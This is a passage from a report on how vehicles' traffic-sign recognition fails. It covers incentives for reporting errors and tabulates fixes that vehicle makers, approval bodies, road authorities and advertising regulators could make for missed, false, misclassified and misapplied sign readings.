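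Part of the reporting system already exists. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that share warnings of construction zones, objects on the road and other hazards through a common data exchange. Unreadable or misleading signs aren't on its list but could be added. Manufacturers may be reluctant to report their own cars' errors, since the reports could become evidence of a defect. An authority that ignored a report might be blamed for a later crash. An agreement on reporting should therefore specify what the manufacturer sends and how soon the authority must reply.

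The table sets out what each party could do about the four errors.

| Error | Vehicle maker | Approval body | Road authority | Advertising regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Train on cluttered scenes and report signs that cars often miss | Score partly hidden signs separately instead of excluding them | Clear obstructions, improve contrast and repeat important signs | Keep bright or crowded displays away from signs and signals |
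| False detection | Train on lookalikes and check size, distance and map | Count every false reading and add lookalikes to track tests | Keep pictures of signs off its own posters | Restrict realistic pictures of signs where the law allows |
| Wrong class | Show "unknown" when part of the sign is hidden | Report wrong readings separately from blank displays | Clear partial obstructions and separate crowded signs | Keep displays from covering or crowding signs |
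| Wrong relevance | Improve lane maps and the matching of signs to lanes | Test with valid signs for different lanes or roads in view | Put signs above their lanes and move side-road signs away | Little, since the signs are official |
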